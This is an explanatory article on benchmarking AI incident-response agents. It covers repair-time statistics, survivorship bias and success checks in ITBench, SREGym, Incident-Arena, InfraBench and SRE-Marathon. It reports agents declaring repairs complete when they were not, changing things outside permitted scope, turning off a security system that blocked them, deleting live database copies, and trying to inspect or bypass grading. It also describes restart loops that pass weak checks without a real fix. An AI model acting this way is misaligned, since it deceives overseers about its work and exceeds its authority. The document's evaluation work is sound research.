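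Blameless, which sold incident-management software, would keep the averages but break them down by severity, by the part of the service affected or by how the company detected the incident. This helps because the incidents in each group are more alike, but it also leaves fewer of them to average.

Managers will probably keep asking for a number. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck (2025) warn that MTTR creates perverse incentives and false insights, but add that engineers can't just tell a business to stop measuring and must offer an alternative.

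### Rerunning the same fault

Most of these statistical objections depend on each real incident happening only once. A benchmark can inject the same fault repeatedly and test two agents on it. If a corrupt disk takes an hour to fix and a wrong port number takes five minutes, both agents get both faults, so the difference between the faults doesn't affect the comparison.

Testing both agents on the same faults can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose again, for illustration, that the logarithms of the repair times have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that 2.0 of the resulting 2.25 variance comes from differences between faults and only 0.25 from luck between runs on the same fault. If each agent gets its own random set of incidents, both sources of variance count, and detecting a 10% difference in geometric mean takes about 3,200 incidents per agent. If both agents get the same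 faults, only the 0.25 counts, and about 350 pairs of runs are enough. Four runs per agent on each of SREGym's 90 tasks would provide 360 pairs.

Repair times in benchmarks also seem to vary less. In ITBench, GPT-4o's average repair time over its 48 successful runs has a standard error of 30 seconds, which implies a coefficient of variation of about 0.7. The variation is low partly because the agent fixed none of the hard faults and because benchmark runs can't go on for days.

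Some luck always remains because repeating a fault never reproduces exactly the same situation. Jha and colleagues found that GPT-4o mitigated one ITBench scenario in six of ten runs, a second in five, and a third in two. They attribute this variation to small differences in the live telemetry, which change what the model writes and therefore what it does next. More runs average this out, but an agent that is faster on these 90 faults still may not be faster on others.

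A company that compares its MTTR before and after installing an agent is comparing different incidents, and it cannot find out how long the later ones would have lasted with the old response. The company could randomly assign incidents to the agent or to its engineers, which would make the two groups alike on average, but it would still need thousands of incidents to detect a modest difference. When a vendor reports that a customer's MTTR fell by 10 or 20%, the drop is usually too small to distinguish from chance. This objection does not apply to an 80% cut, which would have to be questioned on other grounds.

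### Counting only the successes

The benchmark's advantage depends on having a repair time for both agents, and failed runs don't have one. The simplest solution is to leave them out, as ITBench does. Its full mitigation results are below, with a last column added here that counts each failed run as 30 minutes, SREGym's time limit.

| Model | Runs mitigated | MTTR, successful runs only | Mean with failures counted as 1,800 s |
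|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.98% | 245 s | 1,769 s |
| GPT-4o | 11.43% | 282 s | 1,627 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.33% | 776 s | 1,766 s |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.24% | 846 s | 1,798 s |

The small Llama model ranks first by mean time to repair, although it fails 98% of the time and GPT-4o succeeds almost six times as often. Granite's mean is the duration of its only success in 420 runs, so Jha and colleagues could not give it a standard error.

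This is *survivorship bias*. Each model's average covers only the runs it completed, and a weak model probably completes mainly the easy ones. More than half of GPT-4o's successes were on tasks of medium difficulty, which may well take longer to fix. The two models' averages therefore describe different sets of faults, and the benefit of giving both the same tasks is gone. (The gap between them is also smaller than its standard error of about 50 seconds, so it could easily be chance.)

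The bias also favors agents that give up early. An agent that abandons every incident it hasn't fixed within a minute will have an MTTR of less than a minute. Tian and colleagues use the median time for successful repairs in SRE-Marathon, which reduces the effect of a few very slow runs but doesn't remove the advantage of giving up.

### SREGym's cap and the runs that stop early

Clark and colleagues chose SREGym's timeout cap of 1,800 seconds to avoid survivorship bias. The last column of their results table shows the average when the benchmark also caused two unrelated disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes.

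| Agent and model | Runs mitigated | Mean time to diagnose | Mean time to mitigate | Mean time to mitigate, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 176 s | 376 s | 398 s |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 293 s | 702 s | 737 s |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 114 s | 771 s | 885 s |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 675 s | 1,349 s | 1,283 s |

Codex failed to mitigate the incident in 36.3% of its runs. If all of those had counted as 1,800 seconds, they alone would have brought its average repair time to 653 seconds, but its actual average is 376. Even if every other run had taken no time, an average of 376 seconds means that at most 21% of runs could have counted as 1,800 seconds. So at least 15% of Codex's runs, or more than two-fifths of its failures, ended without a working fix and did not count as 1,800 seconds.

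These must be runs in which Codex stopped before the limit, most likely because it submitted a fix that didn't work. Clark and colleagues' stated rule for the cap covers only runs that time out. A run that ends early with a wrong fix could be counted at its submission time or left out of the average. Either way it receives no penalty, and if it is counted, a quick wrong fix lowers the average more than a slow correct one.

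Codex may really be faster than Claude Code as well, but the published averages aren't enough to tell. If they include every run, and each failure were instead counted as 1,800 seconds, Codex's average would be between 653 and 1,029 seconds, depending on how much of its published 376-second average came from successful runs. Claude Code's would be between 702 and 1,141 seconds. The ranges overlap almost completely, so either agent could have the lower average.

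A capped average also mixes up speed and reliability. Under disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 took 114 seconds longer on average, but its success rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. It may have worked more slowly or run out of time more often.

### How the time limit can decide the ranking

Suppose two agents each face the same ten incidents. Agent A fixes two of them in 60 seconds each, and agent B fixes nine in 300 seconds each. All their other runs time out.

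| How failures count | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 60 s | 300 s |
| As 300 s | 252 s | 300 s |
| As 600 s | 492 s | 330 s |
| As 1,800 s | 1,452 s | 450 s |

The last row comes from (2 × 60 + 8 × 1,800) / 10 for A and (9 × 300 + 1 × 1,800) / 10 for B. A looks five times as fast as B when failures are excluded, but B looks about three times as fast when each failure counts as the 30-minute cap. The two averages are equal at a cap of about 369 seconds, so the choice of time limit can decide which agent looks faster.

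A cap of 1,800 seconds favors A too, because it leaves out the time an engineer needs after the agent gives up. If the engineer needs another hour, A's incidents last 4,332 seconds on average and B's last 810.

### Treating failures as unfinished repairs

A run that times out after 1,800 seconds gives only a lower bound on the repair time. The agent would have needed longer than that, if it could have made the repair at all. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived for at least a certain time. Leaving out a timed-out run discards the lower bound, and recording its repair time as 1,800 seconds treats the bound as an exact time.

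A curve showing the share of all runs that the agent has repaired by each point in time is more informative. Agent A's curve rises to 20% at 60 seconds and stays there. B's stays at zero until 300 seconds and then rises to 90%. The height of the curve at the time limit is the agent's pass@1 for mitigation, and its shape shows how quickly the successes came. A is the better choice for an operator who would call in an engineer after four minutes, since B will not have fixed anything by then, but an operator who can wait ten minutes should choose B.

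The curve also gives the *restricted mean time*, which is the average time an incident stays unrepaired up to a chosen limit. It equals the area above the curve up to that limit. For A and a limit of 1,800 seconds, all runs are unrepaired for the first 60 seconds and 80% for the remaining 1,740, so the area is 60 + 0.8 × 1,740 = 1,452 seconds. This is the same as the capped average. A timeout cap is therefore sound as long as the benchmark applies it to every failure and readers understand that the result is an average over the first 30 minutes, not a mean time to repair. Publishing the result for several limits would show whether the ranking depends on the limit.

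Failed runs that stop early can make the average repair time misleadingly low. For example, an agent C might fix six of ten incidents in 300 seconds each and submit a wrong fix after 120 seconds in the other four. If the wrong fixes count as 120 seconds each, C's average is 228 seconds, even though every actual repair took 300 seconds.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for censored data, would also give a wrong result if the four runs were treated as censored at 120 seconds. It assumes that censored runs had the same prospects as the runs that continued. All six runs that continued ended in a repair, so C's curve would reach 100%, as if the agent never failed. C ended the other four runs itself with the service still broken, so they should count as unrepaired right up to the limit. The curve then stops at 60%, and the restricted mean is 900 seconds.

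A median can also account for failures if it covers all runs and ranks every failure as slower than every success. It then needs no cap, provided that more than half of the runs succeed. B and C both have a median of 300 seconds. A has no median because it doesn't repair more than half of its incidents.

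## The case for a stricter definition of success

Pass@1 and repair time both depend on which runs a benchmark counts as successes, so better statistics won't help if the check for success is weak. Some researchers therefore argue that a repair should count only if it lasts and the agent does no harm while making it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), which proposes a way to assess agents that manage cloud systems, warns that an agent can appear to perform well while violating policies or skipping verification.

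A run is an *unsafe success* if it passes its check but the agent did damage or took an unacceptable risk. The damage may be a *side effect*, meaning a change that the repair did not require, such as lost data or widened permissions.

### What three checks accept

The leading benchmarks define a successful mitigation differently. The description of AIOpsLab's check comes from *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a stricter benchmark.

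| Benchmark | A mitigation passes if | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench | The alert has cleared | The fault is still there and will set off the alert again |
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | The services are running but return errors |
| SREGym | The injected fault is gone and the system is healthy | The fix disappears at the next restart, or the agent changed something else |

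ITBench's check is probably the easiest to pass without a real repair. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the Stratus agent in *STRATUS*, found that restarting the failing pods cleared the alert in 8 of 18 mitigation problems. The program that injects the fault does not recognize the replacement pods, so they start without the fault. In a real system, a wrong setting or a failing disk would remain after a restart.

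Clark and colleagues conclude that a generic loop that restarts pods could "solve" these eight problems. They infer this from Stratus's own restarts and did not test such a loop. Solving eight of the 18 problems would give the loop a score of 44% without any diagnosis. Stratus with GPT-4o solved nine, or 50%, and ITBench's own agent scored 9.2% with the same model.

The weak check on ITBench also hid the benefit of Stratus's undo feature, which normally reverses a failed fix before the agent tries another. When Chen and colleagues switched the feature off, Stratus solved three of AIOpsLab's 13 mitigation problems instead of nine, but it still solved nine of 18 on ITBench. They attribute the ITBench result to the restarts, which cleared the alerts before the agent needed to try anything riskier.

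Stratus undoes a fix if the system's severity is higher afterwards. Severity is a weighted count of alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. But widening a permission or deleting a backup might not raise any of the three counts, in which case Stratus would keep the change. An agent's safety mechanism can therefore have the same weakness as a benchmark's check.

Success should also require more than every service being up. In one AIOpsLab problem, a container starts with the wrong program inside. Every pod looked healthy, but 115 of the 117 test requests Stratus sent failed. Stratus detected the problem because it runs its own tests, separately from the benchmark's grader. It then found and replaced the wrong program, and the next 120 requests all succeeded. An agent that checked only the pods might have stopped before fixing the fault.

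SREGym's broader check should catch both of these false passes. A benchmark can also replay the original failure. *Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, describes TraceRoot, a benchmark in which the agent edits the faulty source file and a program then reproduces the incident end to end to test the patch. Three reasoning models fixed all five incidents. Three other models fixed only one each, mostly because they never finished, which a benchmark that grades only written reports would not reveal.

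Fu and colleagues found nothing in the published descriptions of ITBench, AIOpsLab or SREGym about retesting a repair after a wait or a restart, or about checking for changes outside the repair's scope.

### Repairs made with the wrong diagnosis

Other agents besides Stratus also sometimes fix a failure they have misdiagnosed. The table compares all four combinations in SREGym, without added disturbances. The last column follows from the published success rates.

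| Agent and model | Mitigation rate after a right diagnosis | Mitigation rate after a wrong diagnosis | Share of successful mitigations that had a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% | 16% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% | 32% |

A right diagnosis clearly helps, but agents succeeded in 22 to 62% of runs without one. Should those runs count?

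Many engineers would count restoring service as a success even if the fault is still unknown, because it is accepted practice to restore service before understanding the fault. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers usually look for the root cause later, when users are no longer waiting. To restore service, engineers can move work off a faulty machine without knowing which part has failed, restart a program, or revert the latest change, as Cloudflare's engineers did in their December 2025 outage.

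A fix that nobody can explain may not last. SREGym includes *metastable failures*, which are overloads that continue after their trigger has passed. In one task, a hotel-booking application gives up on an internal request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. A short burst of processor load makes requests time out, and the retries then add more load, which makes more requests time out.

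Each of these tasks combines a bad setting in the application with a limit on resources such as processor time or memory. The limit produces no errors of its own, and Clark and colleagues report that agents almost never found it. In some runs, agents got the system working again by correcting the setting and restarting the services, which cleared the excess traffic, but an unnoticed limit could contribute to another overload.

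Wrong diagnoses were especially common on the 13 tasks with kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack. Claude Code mitigated the failure in 29 of its 39 runs on these tasks, but its diagnosis was wrong in 18 of those 29. On the 34 tasks from older benchmarks, its diagnosis was wrong in only 11 of 73 successful mitigations. An agent's mitigation score can therefore stay about the same on unfamiliar failures even when it understands them much less well.

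SREGym's end-to-end score deals with this by requiring a correct diagnosis, but that also rejects good emergency fixes. A benchmark could instead test whether the fix lasts, by restarting the service or repeating the event that set off the failure. Fu and colleagues take this approach. They don't grade diagnoses, because they found that matching text patterns was unreliable and that a grading rubric would be subjective.

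### How Incident-Arena tests a repair

Incident-Arena (September 2026) has 20 tasks on three applications. Thirteen use a chat application that Fu and colleagues built to resemble Slack, six use Frappe's business-management software, and one uses Saleor, an online-shop platform. Twelve tasks have more than one fault. For example, an agent may face both wrong database permissions and a bad setting in the background-job queue.

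The agent can read metrics and logs but has only narrow permissions to change the system. It has an hour, and it can declare the repair complete at any time. The benchmark then shuts the agent down and puts the system through two tests, called gates:

- The *outcome gate* sends simulated user traffic for three minutes and measures response times, errors and the share of requests that succeed. All of these must stay within limits that Fu and colleagues set by measuring the healthy application.
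- The *safety gate* restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, and confirms that the repair is still in place. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task permits.

A run passes only if it clears both gates. The second gate is meant to stop shortcuts such as emptying a queue, granting everyone broad permissions or turning off the traffic. The agent doesn't see the tests, and no language model is involved in grading. Fu and colleagues also checked every task with a scripted solution, to confirm that it passed, and with an agent that did nothing, to confirm that it failed.

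A modified task tested whether an agent could pass by wrongly reporting success. An outside process put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, and the outcome checks failed all 11. Each time, the agent had tested the database during a brief moment when it was working. A benchmark that tested the system only once could make the same mistake.

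### Results on the two gates

Fu and colleagues tested ten combinations of a model and agent software. They ran each three times per task at every available level of reasoning effort, for 3,000 runs in total. Their abstract reports a pass rate of 64.3% for the best configuration. Their conclusion reports 65% for GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort level, but a results chart shows 60.0% for the same setting. Across all its effort levels, GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 59.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54.0%. Muse Spark 1.3 came last with 25.6%.

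The full set of runs divides as follows:

| | Passed the safety gate | Failed the safety gate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the outcome gate | 1,139 | 990 |
| Failed the outcome gate | 246 | 625 |

The agent restored the service in 2,129 runs (71%), all of which would have passed with the outcome gate alone. Only 1,139 runs (38%) passed both gates, because 47% of the repairs broke a safety rule or did not last.

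Some of these 990 runs are not unsafe successes, because the agent did no damage but made a temporary repair. The exact split is also uncertain. The table implies 1,861 failures, including 246 runs that failed only the outcome gate. Fu and colleagues analyze 1,948 failures in their text and count more than 246 runs that failed only that gate. In both versions, each gate accounts for hundreds of failures.

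### Why the right fix often failed

Each task has a reference solution, a short list of actions that repair the system. Of the 2,967 runs with a usable record, 1,638 (55%) included every action on the list. Of those, 966 (59%) passed, and the other 672 failed even though the agent had applied the complete fix.

Agents rarely needed long to get started. The median run reached its first correct action after 3.3 minutes of the hour. What went wrong afterwards varied, and many of the failed runs in Fu and colleagues' analysis belong to more than one of these groups:

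| Problem | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| The fault or the damage it caused was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success before the service had recovered | 756 |
| The agent changed something outside the permitted list | 448 |
| The agent never declared the repair complete | 317 |

*Stopping before recovery* explains about half of the 672 failures with a complete fix. Sometimes the fix hadn't taken effect yet. For example, a queue may still be full of old jobs after an agent corrects the setting that blocked it. More often, the fault had left damage that someone had to clean up, such as duplicate records. Most of these systems never returned to normal during the grading period, so waiting slightly longer would probably not have been enough.

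Repairs lost at restart are easy to miss. Many programs let an operator change a setting in memory without changing the file that the program reads when it starts. A repair made this way restores the service at once, and every test of the running system passes. When the program next restarts, it reads the old value from the file and the incident returns.

*Changes outside the permitted list* mostly affected parts of the system unrelated to the fault (261 of the 439 cases with a detailed record). In another 70 cases, the agent changed a neighboring setting in the right part of the system, and in 57 it changed the correct setting by too much. The remaining 51 involved protected database settings. In 38 runs, the agent fixed the limit on database connections but later undid the fix by raising the limit beyond the allowed maximum.

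Agents also often fixed one fault and overlooked another. On the tasks with several faults, they applied only part of the reference solution in 595 runs, and 15 of those passed. In 549 of the 595, the agent declared the repair complete.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is knowing when to stop. Runs in which the agent made no further changes after a complete fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% when it kept making changes. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19% of the time.

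Agents would not necessarily do better if they stopped sooner. An agent has little reason to continue once its fix is visibly working, while one that still sees errors will keep trying, so the delay may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. Fu and colleagues compared quick and slow runs on the same task, and the quick ones did better on 11 of 12 tasks, by 20 points on average. Harder tasks therefore can't explain the difference, but two runs on the same task can still go differently.

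More reasoning made little difference to the pass rate. For the eight models with five effort levels, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per run more than doubled. The increase is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### InfraBench and the use of a model as judge

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tests repairs after the service has come back. Its 12 tasks include physical servers and storage clusters as well as applications, and the agents have full administrator access. Depending on the task, the benchmark tests the system right after the repair, under continuing load and after a restart, and checks for anything left over from the incident. The researchers ran 18 combinations of agent and model three times on each task.

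They sorted the individual checks into three groups:

| What the checks test | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The system works again | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| The repair lasts | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| The agent cleaned up afterwards | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

As in Incident-Arena, agents restore a service more often than they complete the whole job. But the three groups come from different sets of tasks, so the table doesn't show the same repairs failing one by one. All the clean-up results come from two tasks, one of which supplies 432 of the 486 checks.

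The other clean-up task recreates an incident at a university computing center. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity no longer matched the one on record, and users could not access their data. The best agents usually corrected the identity and restored access, passing 14 of the task's 15 checks, but they left a marker showing the incident as still open. Only one of 54 runs cleared it. This is minor compared with an outage, but an engineer who sees the marker may waste time on an incident that is already over.

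InfraBench gives partial credit, which can make agents look more dependable than they are. Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code earned the highest average score, 89.2%, but only 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) were perfect. Gao and colleagues call the share of perfect attempts "Pass@1", and it is the figure to compare with pass@1 elsewhere.

The two benchmarks also check for dangerous behavior differently. Incident-Arena compares the agent's changes with a fixed list. InfraBench tests whether data and neighboring machines are intact, and it also has a language model read the agent's commands after the run and flag risky ones. The model flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Three destroyed files, including live copies of a database, and two turned off a security system across seven machines because one of its rules was blocking the agent. The other 22 were attempts to inspect or bypass the grading.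 Agents have tried to game the checks in other benchmarks too.

Gao and colleagues warn against taking the small number of flags as evidence that the agents were safe. They have logs for only 515 of the 648 runs, and they recorded the commands that the model flagged but not everything it reviewed. The model may also have missed some commands that it should have flagged.

SREGym's model judge agreed closely with a human expert, but it had the right answer and specific questions to work through. Judging whether behavior is risky is more open-ended, and models can disagree widely. When Fu and colleagues had four models look for suspicious behavior in the same 2,272 runs, one flagged 15% of them and another flagged 68%.

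However, a fixed list can cover only the dangers its author thought of, and a model might recognize others. Some damage is hard to spot by either method. In one InfraBench task, an agent has to recover a damaged database from its log of recent changes. With 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one run opened the database before copying that log. Opening it first can cause the database to discard the data the agent needs. The command looks harmless, so the surest way to catch the damage is to check whether the data is still there.

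### Fixes that an engineer might accept

Critics of Incident-Arena could object that its permitted list rejects some good repairs. An engineer might raise a connection limit above the benchmark's maximum to get through a busy evening, or change another setting with the same effect. The tests are also hidden, so an agent may break a rule that it was never told about and couldn't ask about, as an engineer at a company could.

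This is a fair objection, but it can explain only part of the gap. Changes outside the list occurred in 448 failed runs, about 15% of the total. If engineers would have accepted all of them, and none of those runs had failed for another reason, the overall pass rate would rise from 38% to 53%, still far below the 71% that passed the outcome gate. The true effect must be smaller, since 261 of the changes were in a different part of the system from the fault and many of the runs had other problems.

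The list matters more for comparisons between agents, because a looser list would help some agents more than others. The list was the main reason for about 9% of GPT-6 Astra's failures, but 20% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 31% of Grok 4.7's.

An agent can also pass the benchmark without using its reference solution. In one task, 40 of 150 runs passed, but only about 3% of the 150 included the complete reference fix, so most of the successful agents must have repaired the system another way. Engineers could review a sample of the 448 rejected runs, without knowing the benchmark's verdict, to find out how often the list is too strict.

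Limits are still worth having, because Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents with vague instructions overstepped a boundary in 56 to 68% of runs. Telling the agent the limits would make the test fairer and separate agents that ignore rules from agents that didn't know them. It would also make the test easier, since a list of permitted changes is a hint about where the fault is.

### How much 20 tasks can show

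Twenty tasks are too few to rank agents with confidence. The 95% confidence intervals, which reflect how much a pass rate might change with a different selection of similar tasks, are 43 to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and 39 to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5. They overlap so much that the five-point difference between the two models is weak evidence of which is better.

Most of the tasks use the chat application, and the kinds of fault differ between applications, so it is hard to tell whether an agent struggled with the fault or with the software. A set of 20 tasks may also be too small to include any of the situations in which an agent would do rare but severe damage.

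The gap between the two gates is better supported, because it appears on every task, but its size varies enormously. The share of runs that restored the service but failed the safety gate was only 4% on some tasks and 92% on another, and it was above half on ten of the 20 tasks. A benchmark with a different mix of tasks could easily report an overall figure well above or below 47%. The results are good evidence that an agent can restore service without making a sound repair, but they don't measure how often this happens in real companies.

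### Reporting the gates separately

A pass rate that requires both gates combines very different failures. Two of Incident-Arena's tasks have almost the same pass rate, 49% and 47%, but agents failed them for nearly opposite reasons:

| Task | Passed both gates | Passed only the outcome gate | Passed only the safety gate | Failed both gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business software: deletions and background jobs fail | 74 | 3 | 65 | 8 |
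| Chat application: a leaked lock affects message numbering | 71 | 70 | 0 | 9 |

In the business-software task, most failures were repairs that broke no safety rule but left the service outside its normal range. In the chat task, nearly all were repairs that restored the service but failed the safety gate. The single score doesn't show this difference. Publishing all four counts would show it, and the headline can still be the stricter measure, the share of runs that pass both gates.

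The two kinds of failure have different consequences. If a service is still failing, its alerts are probably still active and an engineer can take over. The harm is roughly the time lost, as in the simple calculation that combines pass@1 with repair time. If the service has recovered but the repair will vanish at the next restart, engineers may stop working on it. The company then has a second incident later, which that calculation leaves out.

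Failures at the two gates also need different remedies. A company whose agent often fails the outcome gate could have the agent watch the service under normal traffic before closing the incident. If the agent often fails the safety gate, the company could restart the service as a test, narrow the agent's permissions or have an engineer approve each change. It would help to divide the safety results into repairs that didn't last, changes outside the permitted scope and lost data, because a restart test does nothing about deleted records.

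Separate results would also help a company decide how much freedom to give an agent. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends increasing an agent's authority only when tests at that level of authority show both recovery and acceptable side effects. An agent that usually finds the right fix but often exceeds its scope could still be useful if it proposes changes for an engineer to approve. One that stays within its limits but stops too early might safely act alone if someone else decides when the incident is over.

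## The case for measuring continuous operation

The end of an incident is hard to define when fixing one problem can start another. On October 19, 2025, a software defect cut off access to DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database service, in northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure began at 11:48 PM and customers could reach the database again by 2:40 AM, but the wider outage lasted until 2:20 PM on October 20.

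Part of the delay came from the recovery itself. EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, uses a management program that must keep renewing a lease on each physical server, which requires the DynamoDB database. Many leases expired during the failure. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work, restarted some of the program's hosts, and restored the leases by 5:28 AM.

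That released a backlog of network updates, so new machines started without working connections. Health checks began to fail on working machines, and an automatic safeguard took healthy capacity out of service until engineers switched it off at 9:36 AM.

A benchmark that stopped at the first successful repair would have recorded a success in under three hours. For reasons like this, Tian and colleagues argue that benchmarks should not score incidents in isolation. In production, problems appear as a stream of noisy alerts rather than as well-defined tasks, several problems may be active at once, and a repair can disturb a service that was working.

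SREGym gives some support to the point about noise. When Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated disturbances, the diagnosis rate fell by 2 to 11 percentage points for all four combinations of agent and model. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In one task the fault was an invalid database password, and an agent considered the password several times but still blamed a memory shortage. However, even with disturbances, a SREGym run ends once the agent submits its repair.

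### Ninety minutes on call

SRE-Marathon, which Tian and colleagues released in September 2026, keeps one system running for 90 minutes. It injects about 60 faults in the first hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, and none in the last half hour. Each fault stays active for 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removes it. About 6 are active at once on average, and 10 or 11 at the peak.

The benchmark uses three demonstration applications: Online Boutique (11 services), Astronomy Shop (20) and Train Ticket (41). The faults come from a catalog of 700, and their mix follows *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), a study of severe incidents at one large cloud service. Some faults are introduced through plausible code changes that pass the service's own tests. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects anything that costs less than a dollar.

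The benchmark starts the agent every 120 seconds and lets it run for up to 110 seconds. Each run is a new process, but the agent can read the full alert history and any notes it saved earlier. The benchmark doesn't tell it when a fault begins or which alerts belong together. Depending on the application, 39 to 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods:

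- *Runbook* uses no language model. It follows a fixed table, such as rolling a service back when its errors rise.
- *ReAct* lets a model alternate between reasoning and tool calls.
- *RAG* collects telemetry and asks a model for one plan per invocation.
- *Keep-agent* uses the same prompt as RAG, but a rule engine groups the alerts first.
- *ORBIT* keeps an agenda of open incidents between invocations.
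- *OpenSRE*, *Codex* and *Claude Code* are existing agents.
- *OpsMem* and *COCA* are diagnosis methods, to which Tian and colleagues added a simple way of making repairs.

Each method except Runbook ran with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, once on each application.

### The Marathon-Score

The headline measure gives credit for three stages of handling a fault:

Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × (1/*N*) × Σ (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

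*N* is the number of injected faults, and the sum runs over all of them. The other letters are each 1 or 0:

- *a* is 1 if the agent *correlates* the fault, meaning that it reports an incident containing at least one alert the fault could have caused. Each reported incident can match only one fault, so putting every alert into one incident earns little.
- *b* is 1 if the agent *locates* the fault by naming exactly the right service and the right artifact, such as a setting or a piece of code.
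- *c* is 1 if the agent *repairs* the fault while it is active. The agent must act on a service that the fault can affect, and the symptom must then disappear and stay away.
- *d* is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation at any time in the run, such as reading a protected secret. This halves the score, even if the benchmark blocks the attempt.

For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for correlation, two-thirds for correlation and location, and a full point for all three stages. Because the score multiplies the stages together, each stage counts only if the earlier ones succeeded. If an agent repairs a fault it never located, *b* is 0, so *abc* is 0 and the agent gets no credit for the repair.

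The score is the average of the percentages of faults correlated, located and repaired, so an agent could score 66.7 without ending a single incident. With Kimi K2.5, ORBIT correlated 76.8% of the faults but located and repaired none, and it scored 25.6.

### Risky actions and harm to users

Tian and colleagues report two further measures that cover the effects of an agent's actions. *Intervention risk* is the share of actions that were out of bounds:

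risk = (*n*out + *n*forb) / (*n*exec + *n*forb)

Here *n*exec counts the actions the agent carried out, *n*out counts those that reached beyond the services affected by the incident, and *n*forb counts attempts at forbidden operations. An agent that carries out ten actions, two of them out of scope, and also attempts one forbidden operation has a risk of (2 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.27.

*Service degradation* estimates how many user requests went badly over the whole run:

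*D* = ∫ min{1, *e*(*t*) + *ℓ*(*t*)} × *q*(*t*) d*t*

At time *t*, *e* is the share of requests that fail, *ℓ* is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and *q* is the number of requests per second. A request can be both slow and unsuccessful, so the minimum caps the combined share at 100%. The *degradation level* is *D* divided by its value in a run with the same fault schedule and no responder. A level below 100% means users were better off than if nobody had acted.

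Suppose a shop receives 10 requests per second and a fault makes 20% of them fail for ten minutes. If nobody acts, *D* is 10 × 0.2 × 600 = 1,200 bad requests. Agent A rolls back the faulty service after four minutes, which leaves 10 × 0.2 × 240 = 480 bad requests and a level of 40%. Agent B also acts after four minutes, but restarts a service that everything else depends on. All requests then fail for two minutes before the shop recovers, which adds 10 × 1 × 120 = 1,200 bad requests to the first 480, for a total of 1,680 and a level of 140%.

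A single-incident benchmark would record two successes, with repair times of four and six minutes. Only the degradation level shows that agent B did more harm than the fault alone would have done.

Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meaningful Availability* that people often stop sending requests during an outage, which makes the outage look smaller on this measure. If traffic halved during agent B's two-minute failure, the agent's total would be 1,080 and its level 90%, so the agent would seem to have helped. Automatic retries can make an outage look larger.

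### Many diagnoses and few repairs

The table gives each result with Kimi K2.5 first and GPT-5.6 Luna second.

| Method | Marathon-Score | Faults repaired | Median time to repair | Degradation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 41.3 / 31.3 | 1.7% / 1.7% | 476 s / 455 s | 92.1% / 84.5% |
| Runbook (no model) | 33.5 | 2.4% | 560 s | 111.0% |
| ORBIT | 25.6 / 25.9 | 0 / 0 | none / none | 92.8% / 98.6% |
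| ReAct | 25.4 / 16.3 | 0.6% / 0 | 709 s / none | 86.9% / 100.8% |
| RAG | 23.5 / 8.2 | 0 / 0 | none / none | 150.5% / 93.5% |
| OpsMem | 19.8 / 21.0 | 0 / 0 | none / none | 124.3% / 77.4% |
| COCA | 19.6 / 28.0 | 2.3% / 1.1% | 786 s / 461 s | 132.3% / 87.6% |
| Claude Code | 13.4 / 14.3 | 0 / 0 | none / none | 103.1% / 80.7% |
| Codex | 8.1 / 20.4 | 1.1% / 2.3% | 456 s / 411 s | 131.7% / 85.6% |
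| OpenSRE | 3.7 / 8.3 | 0 / 0 | none / none | 99.7% / 92.5% |

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, or about four faults in three runs. Keep-agent scored highest, but almost all of its points came from correlating and locating faults. With Kimi K2.5, it completed all three stages for only one fault, and the final stage contributed about 0.2 of its 41.3 points.

Repair time is nearly useless here. Eleven of the 19 configurations have no median because they repaired nothing, and ReAct's median of 709 seconds comes from a single repair. The fastest median, 411 seconds for Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, is based on about four repairs.

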